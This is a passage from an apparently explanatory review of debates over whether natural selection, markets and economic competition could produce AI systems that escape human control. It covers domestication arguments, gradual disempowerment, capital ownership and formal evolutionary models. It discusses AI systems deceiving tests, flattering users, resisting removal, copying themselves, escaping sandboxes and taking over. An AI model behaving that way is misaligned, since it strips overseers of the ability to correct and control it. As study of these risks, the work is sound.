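Müller, Steels and Szathmáry do not consider the breeder scenario safe either, partly because any imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as pesticides select for resistant pests. Suppose a developer tests 100 candidate systems, 10 of which deceive their users, and the test catches 9 of the 10. Only 1 in 91 of the remaining systems is deceptive, down from 1 in 10. But that one has a feature the test misses, and its copies inherit it. If deceptive systems also leave 20 per cent more copies per generation than honest ones, they become the majority after 25 generations, unless someone improves the test.

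The other reason is that AI developers select for cognitive ability, which they measure with benchmarks. The same ability helps a system recognise a test, mislead an examiner or escape a sandbox (a sealed environment for running untrusted software), so each round of successful selection could weaken developers' control. Breeding cattle for milk, by contrast, does not make them better at opening gates, and thousands of years of breeding have made farm animals easier to control.

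This is the most original part of the paper, but it moves quickly from what a system can do to what it will do. Accountants can hide a theft more easily than most people, but most accountants don't steal. Developers can also select for both obedience and ability by refusing to release systems that score well but ignore instructions. How well that works depends on how closely the two traits are linked, which may be hard to predict. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, for example, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) saw selection change a trait that nobody had priced.

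### The domestication argument

Boudry and Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*, which came out before "Evolvable AI". They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions, but object that the two premises use "natural selection" in different senses. The first uses Lewontin's broad sense, which includes breeding by humans, while the second is true only of blind selection, which no one guides. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection in an appendix, on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but they argue that it determines which traits result. Dogs meet the three conditions because they vary, inherit traits and reproduce unequally, yet most are meek because breeders seldom breed from dogs that attack people.

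They support this with the work of the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. A population can be close to the textbook case on one dimension and far from it on another.

| Dimension | Textbook Darwinian case | AI development now |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional errors | Near perfect; copying errors hardly matter |
| Source of variation | Mutation and recombination | Mostly deliberate changes by designers, plus some automated search |
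| Smoothness of the fitness landscape | A small change in the organism has a small effect on its success | Mixed: small updates, but also leaps to new designs |
| Reproductive specialisation | Only certain cells, such as eggs and sperm, pass on genes | Fairly high: developers build new models from stored weights and recipes, seldom from the copy serving a customer |
| Dependence of success on the individual's own features | High | Partial: brand, price and distribution also matter |
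| Route of inheritance | From parents to offspring | Tangled: developers borrow from rivals and from open models |
| Direction by intelligent agents | None | High: people choose most changes and decide what to release |

Boudry and Friederich argue at length for the entries on leaps, inheritance and direction. The others follow from how companies build models today. On most rows, though not reproductive specialisation, AI development is some way from the textbook case. The row on inheritance helps their argument less than they suggest. They say natural selection weakens when lineages mix. That is true of a lineage as a whole, but a single useful trait may spread faster, as antibiotic resistance does among bacteria.

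They give most weight to the last row. In biology, a population is domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and it goes feral if it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. By this criterion, current AI is thoroughly domesticated. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5. It did not evolve from GPT-4 through competition in the wild and copying with slight variations. "Evolvable AI" points to automated searches for better prompts and models, and to agents that deploy themselves, so machines already do part of this work. But AI remains domesticated as long as people decide what to keep and release.

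Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, because an army may want AI that is good at killing, just as some breeders want vicious dogs. In a popular essay with the same title, Boudry (2025) argues that even hostile states would not want AI that turned on its makers or pursued its own aims. If so, the race between states selects for AI that is loyal to its owner and dangerous to enemies. Such AI would be aligned with what its owner wants, but this would not protect anyone else.

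One objection is that a clever system might work out what the breeders want and pretend to have it. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes what it should explain. But that assumption is unnecessary in the case of the developer's imperfect test. Systems may differ by accident in how visible their faults are, and the test removes only the visible ones. Boudry and Friederich's second reply is better. They argue that selection could be responsible for deception only if the deception built up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and they saw no good reason to expect that. The claim that breeding for intelligence weakens the breeder is an attempt to give such a reason.

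### Airliners, reactors and potatoes

Boudry and Friederich then ask whether fierce competition might produce selfish AI even though people do the selecting. They answer with the examples of airlines and nuclear power. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer, because passengers want above all to arrive alive. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in the airline's security, legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, although critics once predicted that competing operators would cut corners until reactors became dangerous.

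Aviation and nuclear power both show that a competitive industry can become safer when its customers, courts or regulators punish harm, which is enough to refute the claim that competition always erodes safety. But neither industry shows that buyers will pay to protect other people. Airline customers die in crashes, so they want the same thing as safety regulators, whereas a lender that buys an AI debt collector suffers nothing when the collector harasses the wrong person. In nuclear power, besides the intrinsic safety of the technology, Boudry himself gives most of the credit to public fear of radiation and the strict rules it led to.

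Boudry and Friederich concede two further differences. Regulators can list the ways a nuclear reactor might fail, such as by losing its coolant, but AI has too many uses for them to list every way it might fail. Designers also do not understand the inner workings of their models. Boudry and Friederich compare this to the long period when farmers bred crops without knowing any genetics and sometimes produced poisonous varieties of potato. They argue that selection was not blind, since people still decided which potatoes to plant. But people discover that a potato is poisonous when someone eats it, whereas an AI system that behaves badly only in rare circumstances may pass every test and sell well before those circumstances arise.

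### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry had already criticised "Evolvable AI" in his own newsletter and in the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). In July 2026 PNAS printed a shorter version of his criticism as a commentary, with a reply from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but he thought the three had overstated how close it was.

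In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) begin with the precautionary principle, under which governments should not wait for scientific certainty before taking cost-effective steps against serious or irreversible harm. They add that when some experts think society could collapse, policy must start from the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want* that the principle ignores what people lose by forgoing a technology. He blames it for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuels burned in place of nuclear power. He still accepts special caution where a harm would be catastrophic and permanent, so the two sides are closer on policy than their language suggests.

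The next dispute was about testing. Müller and colleagues argued that developers can judge complex AI only by its "phenotype", or visible behavior, and that such tests will miss rare catastrophic failures. In reply, Boudry pointed out that dog breeders worked this way for thousands of years. But a breeder could tolerate misjudging one dog. A company may run the same model on thousands of machines, so a fault that occurs once in a million conversations will soon appear.

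They disagreed more deeply about deception. Müller and colleagues wrote that deceptive AI could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire further abilities, including the ability to copy itself with variation. Boudry denied that AI systems deceive in the relevant sense. A moth with false markings deceives predators because the genes for those markings spread when the trick works. According to Boudry, once a language model is in use, its future copying does not depend on fooling anyone.

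That last claim is doubtful. If an assistant keeps its users by flattering them, its developer has a reason to reuse the training recipe, which then spreads because the flattery worked. Boudry cites the researcher Eric Drexler, who observes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and that whole systems do not face pressure to survive. But genes are only parts of organisms too. Boudry's own criterion is a feedback loop of unequal copying, and by that criterion a training recipe can have the same kind of stake as a gene. The better defence is that developers are part of the loop and can break it by treating flattery as a fault and training it out.

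Müller and colleagues cited reports of AI systems that copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and of others that broke into computers and copied themselves there. They agreed that evolution had not yet produced this behavior, but argued that it opened a path to the ecosystem scenario. A reader of Boudry's response added that OpenAI models had escaped from a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. By the biologists' standard, an escaped system is feral only if it can reproduce without human permission. For it to evolve, its copies must also differ in ways that they pass on, and must last long enough for those differences to matter. These abilities make the ecosystem scenario possible, but they don't show that it has begun.

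Both sides accept that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Boudry made this point in Quillette, adding that what the selectors reward also matters, and noted that "Evolvable AI" appeared to agree. "Evolvable AI" calls for centralised and complete human control over the copying of AI, and Boudry supports its proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Boudry and Friederich had conceded from the start that AI systems could become as dangerous as Hendrycks fears if they competed and reproduced without supervision for many generations.

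### When AI systems do the breeding

Boudry and Friederich also argue that selection will still not be blind if AI systems start to design their own successors, because very intelligent systems would plan their own development. A superintelligent AI would have no reason to leave its future to trial and error. Readers could easily mistake this argument for reassurance.

This may well be right, but then people are no longer the breeders, and what happens to them depends on the goals the AI systems plan towards. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares three ways in which AI might evolve: Darwinian selection, the inheritance of acquired traits, and evolution that an agent directs itself. It warns that the abilities that make AI systems more powerful may also move them faster towards whatever a mistaken objective rewards, without correcting the mistake. Foresight would not help if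 a system used it to work out how to score well on a bad test.

People could also lose control of AI that has no selfish drive. *Instrumental succession*, a paper from August 2026, describes AI that pursues only the intermediate aims people gave it, such as gaining ability. As its power grows, it takes on more responsibility for those aims, until it exceeds human control simply by continuing what people started. This could happen even if Boudry's case against an evolved will to dominate is entirely correct.

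### Are paying customers breeders?

Most AI systems now succeed or fail in a market, and it is not obvious whether a market selects them as a breeder would or as an ecosystem would. Boudry counts consumers, designers and regulators among the selectors, and so treats the market as a form of domestication. Rana and Singh list market performance, along with survival and evasion, among the selection pressures that can drive an evolutionary loop. A market partly resembles both a breeder and an ecosystem. A company decides which models to build and release, as a breeder would, but millions of separate purchases set the criteria for success, and no one checks whether the overall result is what people wanted.

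Darwin described a similar process, "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. He placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection. Boudry and Friederich mention the concept but make little use of it, although it fits AI customers well. Customers select for what they notice and pay for, such as speed, low cost and a pleasant manner. They do not select against traits they cannot see or traits that harm only other people. The office manager who kept the assistant that was hard to remove was selecting in this way without realizing it.

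Boudry's argument is strongest for rudeness, uselessness and open disobedience, because customers quickly abandon systems that show them. Hendrycks's is strongest for dependence, flattery and faults that appear late. A regulator or developer can move a trait from the second group to the first by making it visible, for example by publishing how long it takes to remove each assistant.

Rana and Singh propose a way to tell when a system is leaving the breeder's hands. They would check for five things:

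- whether it can start new copies of itself;
- whether its prompts, memories or tools persist in later versions;
- whether it can rewrite them;
- what pressures favour some versions over others;
- which outside systems it can reach, such as web browsers and cloud servers.

Rana and Singh propose asking, "Can this system become a lineage?" A business agent that saves its memory, edits its own instructions and competes for customers already has most of the properties a lineage needs. It usually lacks the power to rent a server and start a copy of itself without anyone's approval, a power Rana and Singh would forbid. They would also require developers to record each system's descent, so that a regulator who found a dangerous trait could trace where it had spread.

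Their test applies to the AI system, but a market can also become more like an ecosystem because the buyers change. In Critch's production web, automated firms trade mainly with one another. If AI agents choose which AI services to buy, people's preferences affect selection only through the instructions people gave those agents. A purchasing agent that serves its owner faithfully would pass those preferences on, and might notice hidden faults that the owner would miss. An agent that merely meets its targets would reward suppliers that help it meet them.

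## The case that owners keep control if AI systems serve them

Suppose purchasing agents and all the other AI systems people rely on serve their owners faithfully. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Tom Davidson think some people would then keep control even if nobody worked and AI systems made nearly every decision. A shareholder who has never seen the company's factory still collects dividends and can vote against the directors. Christiano made a similar point when he asked Critch where a firm that obeyed its shareholders would spend money against their interests.

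Greenblatt and Davidson give four reasons why people would keep control. People own the capital, meaning the chips, factories, land and shares that produce income. If AI systems earn anything themselves, governments can tax it, at more than 50 per cent if necessary, and give the money to people. Owners and officials can ask capable AI systems where a policy is leading. People who hold power want to keep it, so they will act when they learn they are about to lose it.

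Greenblatt puts most weight on self-interest, because it doesn't require rivals to cooperate. He expects directors to refuse any AI system that would run the company for the sake of its mission and over their heads. An owner's AI can pursue money as hard as anyone else's and still leave the owner to decide how to spend it. (This assumes that staying in charge costs the owner little, which Krueger disputes.)

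Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, also expects property to protect owners' comfort and legal rights, but he doesn't argue, as Greenblatt and Davidson do, that they would keep control. In *The Moral Argument for Giving AIs Autonomy* he accepts that humanity's share of wealth and decision-making may fall very low. He thinks individuals could still live as well as before or better, and that a peaceful decline need not be bad if AI systems have minds that deserve freedom.

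### Could AI systems save money?

If AI systems remain property, all the income from their work goes to their owners. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson sees no reason why competition would change this. An owner can compete by letting an AI system make as much money as it can, unsupervised, and keep the proceeds.

AI systems might come to own things for other reasons. Barnett imagines a billionaire who dies and leaves behind an AI system that keeps pursuing what it believes the billionaire wanted. Other people might create independent AI systems much as they have children. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Dos Capital* that if the law lets AI systems hold capital, those instructed to seek the best returns will earn them and end up controlling all the capital.

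Davidson also expects that if AI systems did earn wages, those wages would fall to the cost of the computing that runs them. The economist Thomas Malthus reasoned similarly about people, who he thought would multiply until their wages bought only the bare necessities. Suppose an AI accountant costs $1 an hour to run and earns $5. Someone can then profit by renting more chips and starting another copy. The copies compete for clients, and the price of accounting falls towards $1. If chips are scarce, the copies bid up the rent on chips instead, and the cost of running each copy rises towards $5. Either way, the AI accountant spends its whole wage on computing. The people who own the chips collect the rent, so they have all the disposable income, and firms go on producing what people want to buy.

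Barnett is less sure that wages would fall so far. Human workers now earn much more than subsistence because capital is plentiful relative to labour, and the first AI workers would enter the same market. In his example, if GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, owned itself and sold its services for $20 a month, it could pay for its own hosting and perhaps have some money left. Regulations that made new AI systems expensive to create could keep AI workers' wages high indefinitely. A legal cap on their number, which might be proposed for safety, would therefore enrich the existing ones if they could own property.

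Duvenaud objected that Davidson's argument would also imply that no company could grow very large. Competition keeps most companies' revenue close to their costs, yet some become enormous because they earn a little more than they spend, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting advantage from their size. Davidson replied that AI systems could save nothing if wages fell all the way to costs, but conceded that wages would probably settle slightly above them. Even one exception could matter a great deal. If 100 AI systems start out equal and 99 break even while one grows by 10 per cent a year, that one will be larger than the other 99 combined within 50 years.

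Duvenaud also pointed out that an AI-run firm has a lot of freedom in what it counts as a cost. It can buy chips, train a successor or pay another AI-run firm for research, and its accounts will show expenses and no profit. The government then has nothing to tax and the shareholders get no dividend, but the firm has grown. Davidson found this a distinctive way for the economy to shift towards what AI systems prefer, and noted that it would happen even if AI systems earned no wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), who study taxation, describe a late stage of automation in which AI systems produce most economic value and use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption.

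Shareholders could stop a firm from spending its surplus by demanding a dividend, as long as the AI system running the firm obeyed them. They would then keep the surplus whatever AI systems earned. But if the system disobeyed, low AI wages would not protect them, because the firm could spend their money before it counted as anyone's income. Low wages therefore protect shareholders much less than the systems' loyalty does.

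### The landowners and the factories

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that passive owners can keep up with rapid change. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held nearly all the capital in most societies and controlled politics. Factories, canals and railways then needed huge investments, which they were in the best position to make. Yet within 100 to 200 years the aristocrats had become minor players or irrelevant.

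Millidge's explanation starts with the form of capital. Wealth had been held as farmland, but the high returns suddenly shifted to factories and mines. Today's owners hold houses, patents and company shares, but the high returns may come from AI systems, computing power or something nobody can yet name. Owning a little of everything through an index fund may not solve this, because such funds mostly hold established companies, while newcomers capture most of the growth in a period of upheaval. Many newcomers also need little outside money, because they start with one factory or one successful app and reinvest what it earns.

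Owners also lose out when they can't tell what their property is worth to someone else. Landlords knew roughly what a field would yield and could charge almost all of the surplus as rent. They had no idea what a cotton mill on the same field would earn, but the mill owner did, and kept what was left after rent. Millidge expects independent AI agents to build up capital in this way, even if people own all the capital at the start.

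The losses compound. If existing owners lose 1 per cent of their share to newcomers in each round of investment, they hold half of the total after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks established owners have captured less than half of new value both then and now. If they lose half their share each round, they hold less than 1 per cent after 7 rounds. Faster growth makes each round shorter. Owners may still get richer as their share shrinks, because the total grows.

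This calculation assumes that people never regain any of the share they lose. Suppose that they lose 1 per cent of their share each round, but a tax returns to them 4 per cent of whatever AI systems hold. Their share then settles at 80 per cent, where the loss equals the tax. With a tax of 1 per cent, it would settle at 50 per cent. Millidge is right that a small repeated loss eventually leaves people with almost nothing if no government acts to offset it.

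Readers of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong argued about whether the aristocrats really lost. One pointed out that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Others answered that this counts only the families who survived as nobles. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles, and few of their descendants can live on rent from land. Millidge's argument allows for rich heirs, because he thinks the aristocrats were disempowered only in relative terms. A minor rich person today, he thinks, probably lives better than a powerful lord did. He expects humanity's disempowerment to be relative too.

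Another reader argued more persuasively that the industrialists outdid the landowners because they knew more and worked for themselves. If people had AI systems that were both competitive and aligned with their owners, they would be like an aristocracy that owned a certain share of the capital and had the same share of all industrialists and workers devoted to making it richer. Those industrialists would find new investments and report honestly on the old ones. Millidge sees little direct commercial incentive to build independent agents instead of obedient ones, though he thinks independent ones could arise through mistakes, malice or a slow increase in autonomy. His essay makes a good case that owners will lose control if they merely hold shares while independent agents compete with them, but the case is much weaker if the owners' agents are loyal.

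Owners would still need to know whether their AI agents are loyal. Investors already have little control over their companies' managers, who understand the business better and care about it more. Millidge expects this gap to widen when AI systems run firms at a speed and complexity that shareholders can't follow, so people could pass the point of no return while they still own nearly everything.

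### Property depends on the state

In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), Kulveit questions whether ownership would still mean anything. He observes that a property right is often a row in a database run by a state or a company, and that it has force because the state is able and willing to enforce it. An economist who assumes that property stays secure is therefore also making an assumption about who holds power.

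Davidson replied, in their earlier exchange, that property already depends entirely on the state, and asked why the danger would grow when income shifted from wages to capital. Duvenaud answered that wages limit the harm of losing property. A worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. If nobody can earn a wage, everyone is in the pensioner's position. They would depend on a state that, if Kulveit is right, needs them less than before.

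Taxation has the same weakness. Davidson's tax of more than 50 per cent protects people only if the government wants to collect it and share the revenue. It also helps only the people that government represents. Poor countries have caught up with rich ones largely by putting underused workers to better use, and Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expects this to stop working once machines can replace workers. A country with little capital would then have little to tax, and its voters have no say over taxes in the countries where the AI companies are based. Trammell argues that only a global and steeply progressive tax on capital, or on the income from it, could stop inequality from becoming extreme, unless the rich become unprecedentedly generous.

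Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, are more hopeful about a state's willingness to pay. They note that nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people whose work the market values little, especially the elderly. This is evidence against the idea that states support only those they need. But the elderly vote, and the workers who pay for them expect to grow old themselves, whereas the owners of AI companies would not expect to become poor.

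To make support more secure, governments could give people control of capital as well as money. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control they give:

| Proposal | What people receive | Their control over the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | They vote for politicians, who tax and regulate firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from capital that the state owns | Their government also votes as a shareholder, even if a firm moves abroad |
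| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They vote as shareholders and collect dividends directly |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Equipment and buildings of their own | They can shut down or even destroy what they own |

The kill switch is meant to replace the strike. Owners could stop production by turning off their machines, as workers can by staying at home. Trammell and Ho offer it mainly as an extreme case to illustrate the principle. They acknowledge the immense risk of fitting vital infrastructure with the means to destroy it, but it is the only proposal in the table that does more than change entries in a database. Davidson suggests something close to the third row. The state would give everyone money from AI taxes, make them invest it and let them spend only the returns. People would then not need a new decision in their favour every year, but they would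 still need the state to enforce their claims.

In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, Dwarkesh Patel proposes that AI systems should benefit from existing laws, contracts and property rights, so that they have a reason to uphold them. He wants their support because people's whole stake would depend on these institutions. His proposal is hard to reconcile with Davidson's first defence, in which people are safe because AI systems own nothing.

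### What happened to the kings

Kulveit's example of Britain's tax authority also applies to income. The authority descends from offices that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in what people paid and could spend the money, but the crown has since lost both powers. Future institutions might similarly collect income on behalf of human owners who have little say in how it is earned or used.

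A reader objected that kings didn't lose their power peacefully. Besides the English kings who were executed or deposed, the reader named George III, whose unpopular taxes cost him the American colonies in a war, and Louis XVI of France, whom the revolutionaries executed. After that, Parliament could get its way without force. In the equivalent story about AI, AI systems would overthrow some governments by force, and the rest would then give way without a fight. That is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

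Another reader doubted that kings had held so much power. Medieval kings depended on wealthy nobles, who removed kings they disliked. The nobles kept the crown because it gave them a way to settle disputes with each other. On this view, formal authority lasts as long as it is useful to those with real power. Human owners who contributed nothing to the economy would then have reason to worry, although a loyal AI system, unlike a noble, has no ambitions of its own.

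The reader who raised the executions also suggested a peaceful cause, which supports Kulveit's argument better than the crown's legal position does. Most of the best writers were commoners, and some of the kings and aristocrats who read them were sincerely persuaded to give up power. AI systems that write most of what people read could persuade people to give up control in a similar way. But the reader thought the French court put up with Voltaire because no defender of the aristocracy was as witty. If people paid for even 1 per cent of the AI systems producing books and videos, those systems might argue for human control as entertainingly as the others argued against it.

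### Would owners get good advice?

Greenblatt's case depends on owners learning about a threat in time. He requires only that they ask at some point whether a given arrangement will leave them powerless, because an AI system that serves them would tell them. They do not have to supervise their AI systems closely. Davidson adds that gradual change gives people time to see what is going wrong and to use powerful AI to fix it.

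Kulveit thinks this overestimates how freely leaders act, since the institutions they nominally run reward them with status and money for their service. He imagines a helpful AI adviser telling a citizen that people are losing influence and that the remedy is a massive reform of government. The adviser then says it can't help with that, because the plan might be illegal and other AI systems loyal to the government are watching them both. Duvenaud said that political leaders already often choose bad advisers when better ones are available.

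Davidson himself raised perhaps the most troubling objection while trying to argue the other side. People may prefer AI systems that flatter them and their political allies. Companies that sell such systems do well, and drop the frank ones because their answers embarrass the company. Managers then can't admit, even to each other, that their product misleads people, so the owners lose access to honest advice too. This could happen even though the company knows how to build a truthful system. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it unlikely on a large scale, because customers can check many answers, honesty on those may carry over to the rest, and employees would want the truth for themselves.

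It is also hard to say what an owner wants when an AI adviser can change those wants. Kulveit compares people dealing with far more capable AI systems to a five-year-old with her parents, who can change most of what she wants, often without force or deceit, by explaining consequences or showing her something new. If an AI adviser influences its owner this much, the owner may approve every decision without having much influence over any of them. Davidson would answer that people own the AI systems that influence them. But that helps only those who decide what their adviser is for, and most people get theirs from a company.

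### How many people would keep control?

In 2025 Duvenaud pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers were. They were shut out because the companies stayed private and because of rules that protect small investors. Another participant replied that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they don't shift wealth from people to AI. The rules favour the people who are allowed to invest. When a company does list its shares, anyone can buy them, but its early backers have already benefited from its fastest growth.

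Private companies held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold about 19 per cent now, according to Trammell. He also reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 per cent held no shares in 2022, even indirectly. The poorer half have about half of their wealth in housing, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to an automated economy. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. For American incomes it is now 0.42. Trammell suggests that full automation could push it to around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

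Talent and hard work would also do little to change who is rich. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes the argument that AI will take over entrepreneurs' work too, and that equally good AI advisers will earn everyone the same return, so the distribution of wealth will stay roughly as it was at the start. Trammell expects the distribution to become more unequal, because the rich tend to save more and can make investments closed to others. Duvenaud says in his interview with Wiblin that the English aristocracy saw the new wealth appearing but mostly failed to share in it. People who start with no capital would be in a much worse position.

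Davidson and Greenblatt accept most of this. Davidson says that the economic forces point strongly towards concentrated wealth, and Greenblatt does not think a typical person should find his argument reassuring. But they deny that all humans would lose control. Davidson guesses that this outcome, with AI systems aligned, is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He classes the more likely result as power concentration because people still decide what happens, even though they might gain that position through markets alone, without a coup. If the danger is a small group of powerful people, spreading ownership and guarding against coups makes sense, and keeping humans in jobs that AI does better achieves much less.

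Critics reply that for someone with no shares and no way to earn a wage, it may hardly matter whether a few people or no people are in charge. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett estimates about a one in three chance that human wages fall below what a person needs to live on within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He stresses that dividends, welfare and charity could still support people well, but whoever controls the capital would have a lot of influence over all three. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, sees an unlikely but serious danger that the economy becomes radically concentrated and breaks democratic institutions.

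The remaining owners might also have to keep competing. One critic of Greenblatt asked whether a country that spends heavily on its citizens would lose to one that spends only on power. Greenblatt had already argued that keeping everyone alive would cost a rich AI economy very little. The critic partly accepted this but doubted that energy and land for people would be so cheap. Greenblatt is probably right once the economy has grown enough, but people's survival would then depend on the owners' willingness to pay. Trammell and Ho describe a world in which robot owners support everyone else only because each expects the others to, and say they know of nobody who proposes relying on such an arrangement.

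## A model in which the outcome depends on how humans respond

Hendrycks and his critics argued mostly in words, but in April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he noted that Hendrycks put the chance of doom above 80 per cent, and that evolutionary biology and economics are both full of models Hendrycks could have used. Cowen wanted any such model to reflect that people will, at least in the early days, copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, and that people can write contracts that tie an AI system's rewards to its work, as employers do with staff.

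Both suggestions concern how people respond to AI. Economists have since modeled the process, and their conclusions depend heavily on which human responses the models allow.

### Machines that build machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which firms use machines to make consumer goods and more machines. Each machine runs software that determines how it divides its output between the two, and it copies that software into every machine it makes. Firms decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always unplug it. In an efficient economy, every machine makes one replacement for itself, and the rest of its output is consumer goods. Then a copying error produces a machine that makes slightly more than one copy of itself.

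If buyers can tell exactly what software a machine runs, the price of these greedy machines falls, firms give them less electricity, and they die out. But Ely and Szentes prove that if buyers see only a slightly inaccurate measure of how many copies a machine makes, the economy has only one stable state, in which machines build only machines and people consume nothing. This holds however small the inaccuracy is.

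Suppose, for example, that the measure can be wrong by up to 10 per cent either way, that errors become steadily rarer as they get larger, and that firms destroy the copies of any machine they detect making too many. A machine that makes 5 per cent too many copies is detected one time in eight, which is often enough to stop it spreading. A machine that makes only 1 per cent too many is detected one time in 200, so its descendants still increase by about half a per cent per generation. No firm could gain by changing what it buys or sells, so the efficient economy is an equilibrium in the game-theoretic sense, but a few such machines are enough to upset it.

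The proof relies on large errors being rare. If every error up to 10 per cent were equally likely, a machine that makes 1 per cent too many copies would be detected one time in 20, and people could stop it by destroying its copies. Cowen raised a broader objection in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He welcomed an earlier draft for finally modelling these claims, but noted that the people in it could respond to a greedy machine only by destroying it once they detected it. He suggested adding contracts, and production costs that rise as machines multiply.

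### Help after a shared failure

People play a larger role in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT. Samuel Butler thought machines would probably treat people kindly because the machines' existence depended on people. Lo and Zhao ask when natural selection would produce this result.

In the model, a copy of an AI system can put everything it earns into making more copies (self-directed behaviour) or spend part of its earnings on a service for people, such as public health (aligned behaviour). "Aligned" here means aligned with the interests of humans in general, so an AI system that faithfully does what a debt collector wants might not qualify.

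Aligned behaviour could survive selection even though aligned copies multiply more slowly in normal times. Copies of the same model share weights, data centres and software, so they can all fail at once, and they may then need people to repair and restart them. If people prefer to restore the copies that helped them, an aligned lineage gives up a little growth in each normal cycle of training and deployment but gains an advantage after a failure.

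A lineage does best if only some of its copies put conduct ahead of the task. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) explains this with a simpler case. In 80 per cent of generations, only the copies that complete a task reproduce, and in the other 20 per cent, only the copies that follow a rule of conduct do. A copy that always chooses the task has an 80 per cent chance of reproducing. But if every copy does so, the whole lineage dies out in the first generation where only rule-followers reproduce. The lineage grows fastest if 80 per cent of its copies do the task and 20 per cent follow the rule, although a copy that chooses at random in those proportions has only a 68 per cent chance of reproducing.

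The same reasoning applies to help after a failure. Suppose aligned behaviour costs a tenth of a copy's earnings, and a lineage goes through 49 normal cycles and one failure. People restore all the aligned copies and no others, and no copy can restore itself. The table compares the sizes of lineages with different shares of aligned copies, as percentages of the size a lineage would reach without the cost of aligned behaviour or any failure.

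| Share of copies that are aligned | Size after 49 normal cycles | Share restored after the failure | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| 5% | 78 | 5% | 3.9 |
| 20% | 37 | 20% | 7.4 |
| 50% | 8.1 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 100% | 0.6 | 100% | 0.6 |

The lineage with 20 per cent aligned copies ends up about 13 times as large as the one in which every copy is aligned. This holds even if none of the copies understands why or cares about people.

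### How much alignment survives

Lo and Zhao derive a formula for the aligned share of the lineage that grows fastest in the long run. When people help only after failures, the share is:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

The symbols have these meanings:

- f is the share of the lineage's copies that behave in the aligned way. If the formula gives less than 0 or more than 1, f is 0 or 1.
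- p is the probability of a shared failure in one cycle of training and deployment.
- c is the fraction of a copy's normal earnings that aligned behaviour costs.
- s is how accurately people direct their help. They restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s.
- r is 2s − 1, the difference between those two probabilities. It is 0 if people help at random and 1 if they never make a mistake.
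- hA is the number of copies that a copy leaves after a failure without human help.
- hH is the number of further copies it leaves if people restore it.

The term p/c is the value of the insurance, which is higher when failures are common and the premium is low. The term with 1 − s subtracts the help that reaches self-directed copies by mistake, because a copy that gets help anyway has less reason to accept the premium. The term with hA/hH subtracts the effect of self-repair, which makes human help less necessary.

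If the failure probability is 2 per cent per cycle (p = 0.02) and the cost is 10 per cent (c = 0.10), the aligned share with perfect targeting and no self-repair is 0.02/0.10, or 20 per cent. If people are right 95 per cent of the time, s is 0.95 and r is 0.90. Their mistakes lower the share by 0.98 × 0.05/0.90, about 5 percentage points, to about 15 per cent. If copies can also repair themselves a tenth as well as people can repair them, the share falls by another 11 points, to about 4 per cent.

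Aligned behaviour can also disappear. With these values of p and c, it does so once s falls to about 0.855, even if AI systems can't repair themselves at all. Guessing would be right half the time, but people have to be right about six times in seven before selection favours any alignment. With perfect targeting, aligned behaviour disappears once hA/hH reaches about 0.204, when AI systems are about a fifth as good at restoring themselves as people are at restoring them. The incentive can therefore vanish while AI systems still depend on people.

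### Benefits that rivals share

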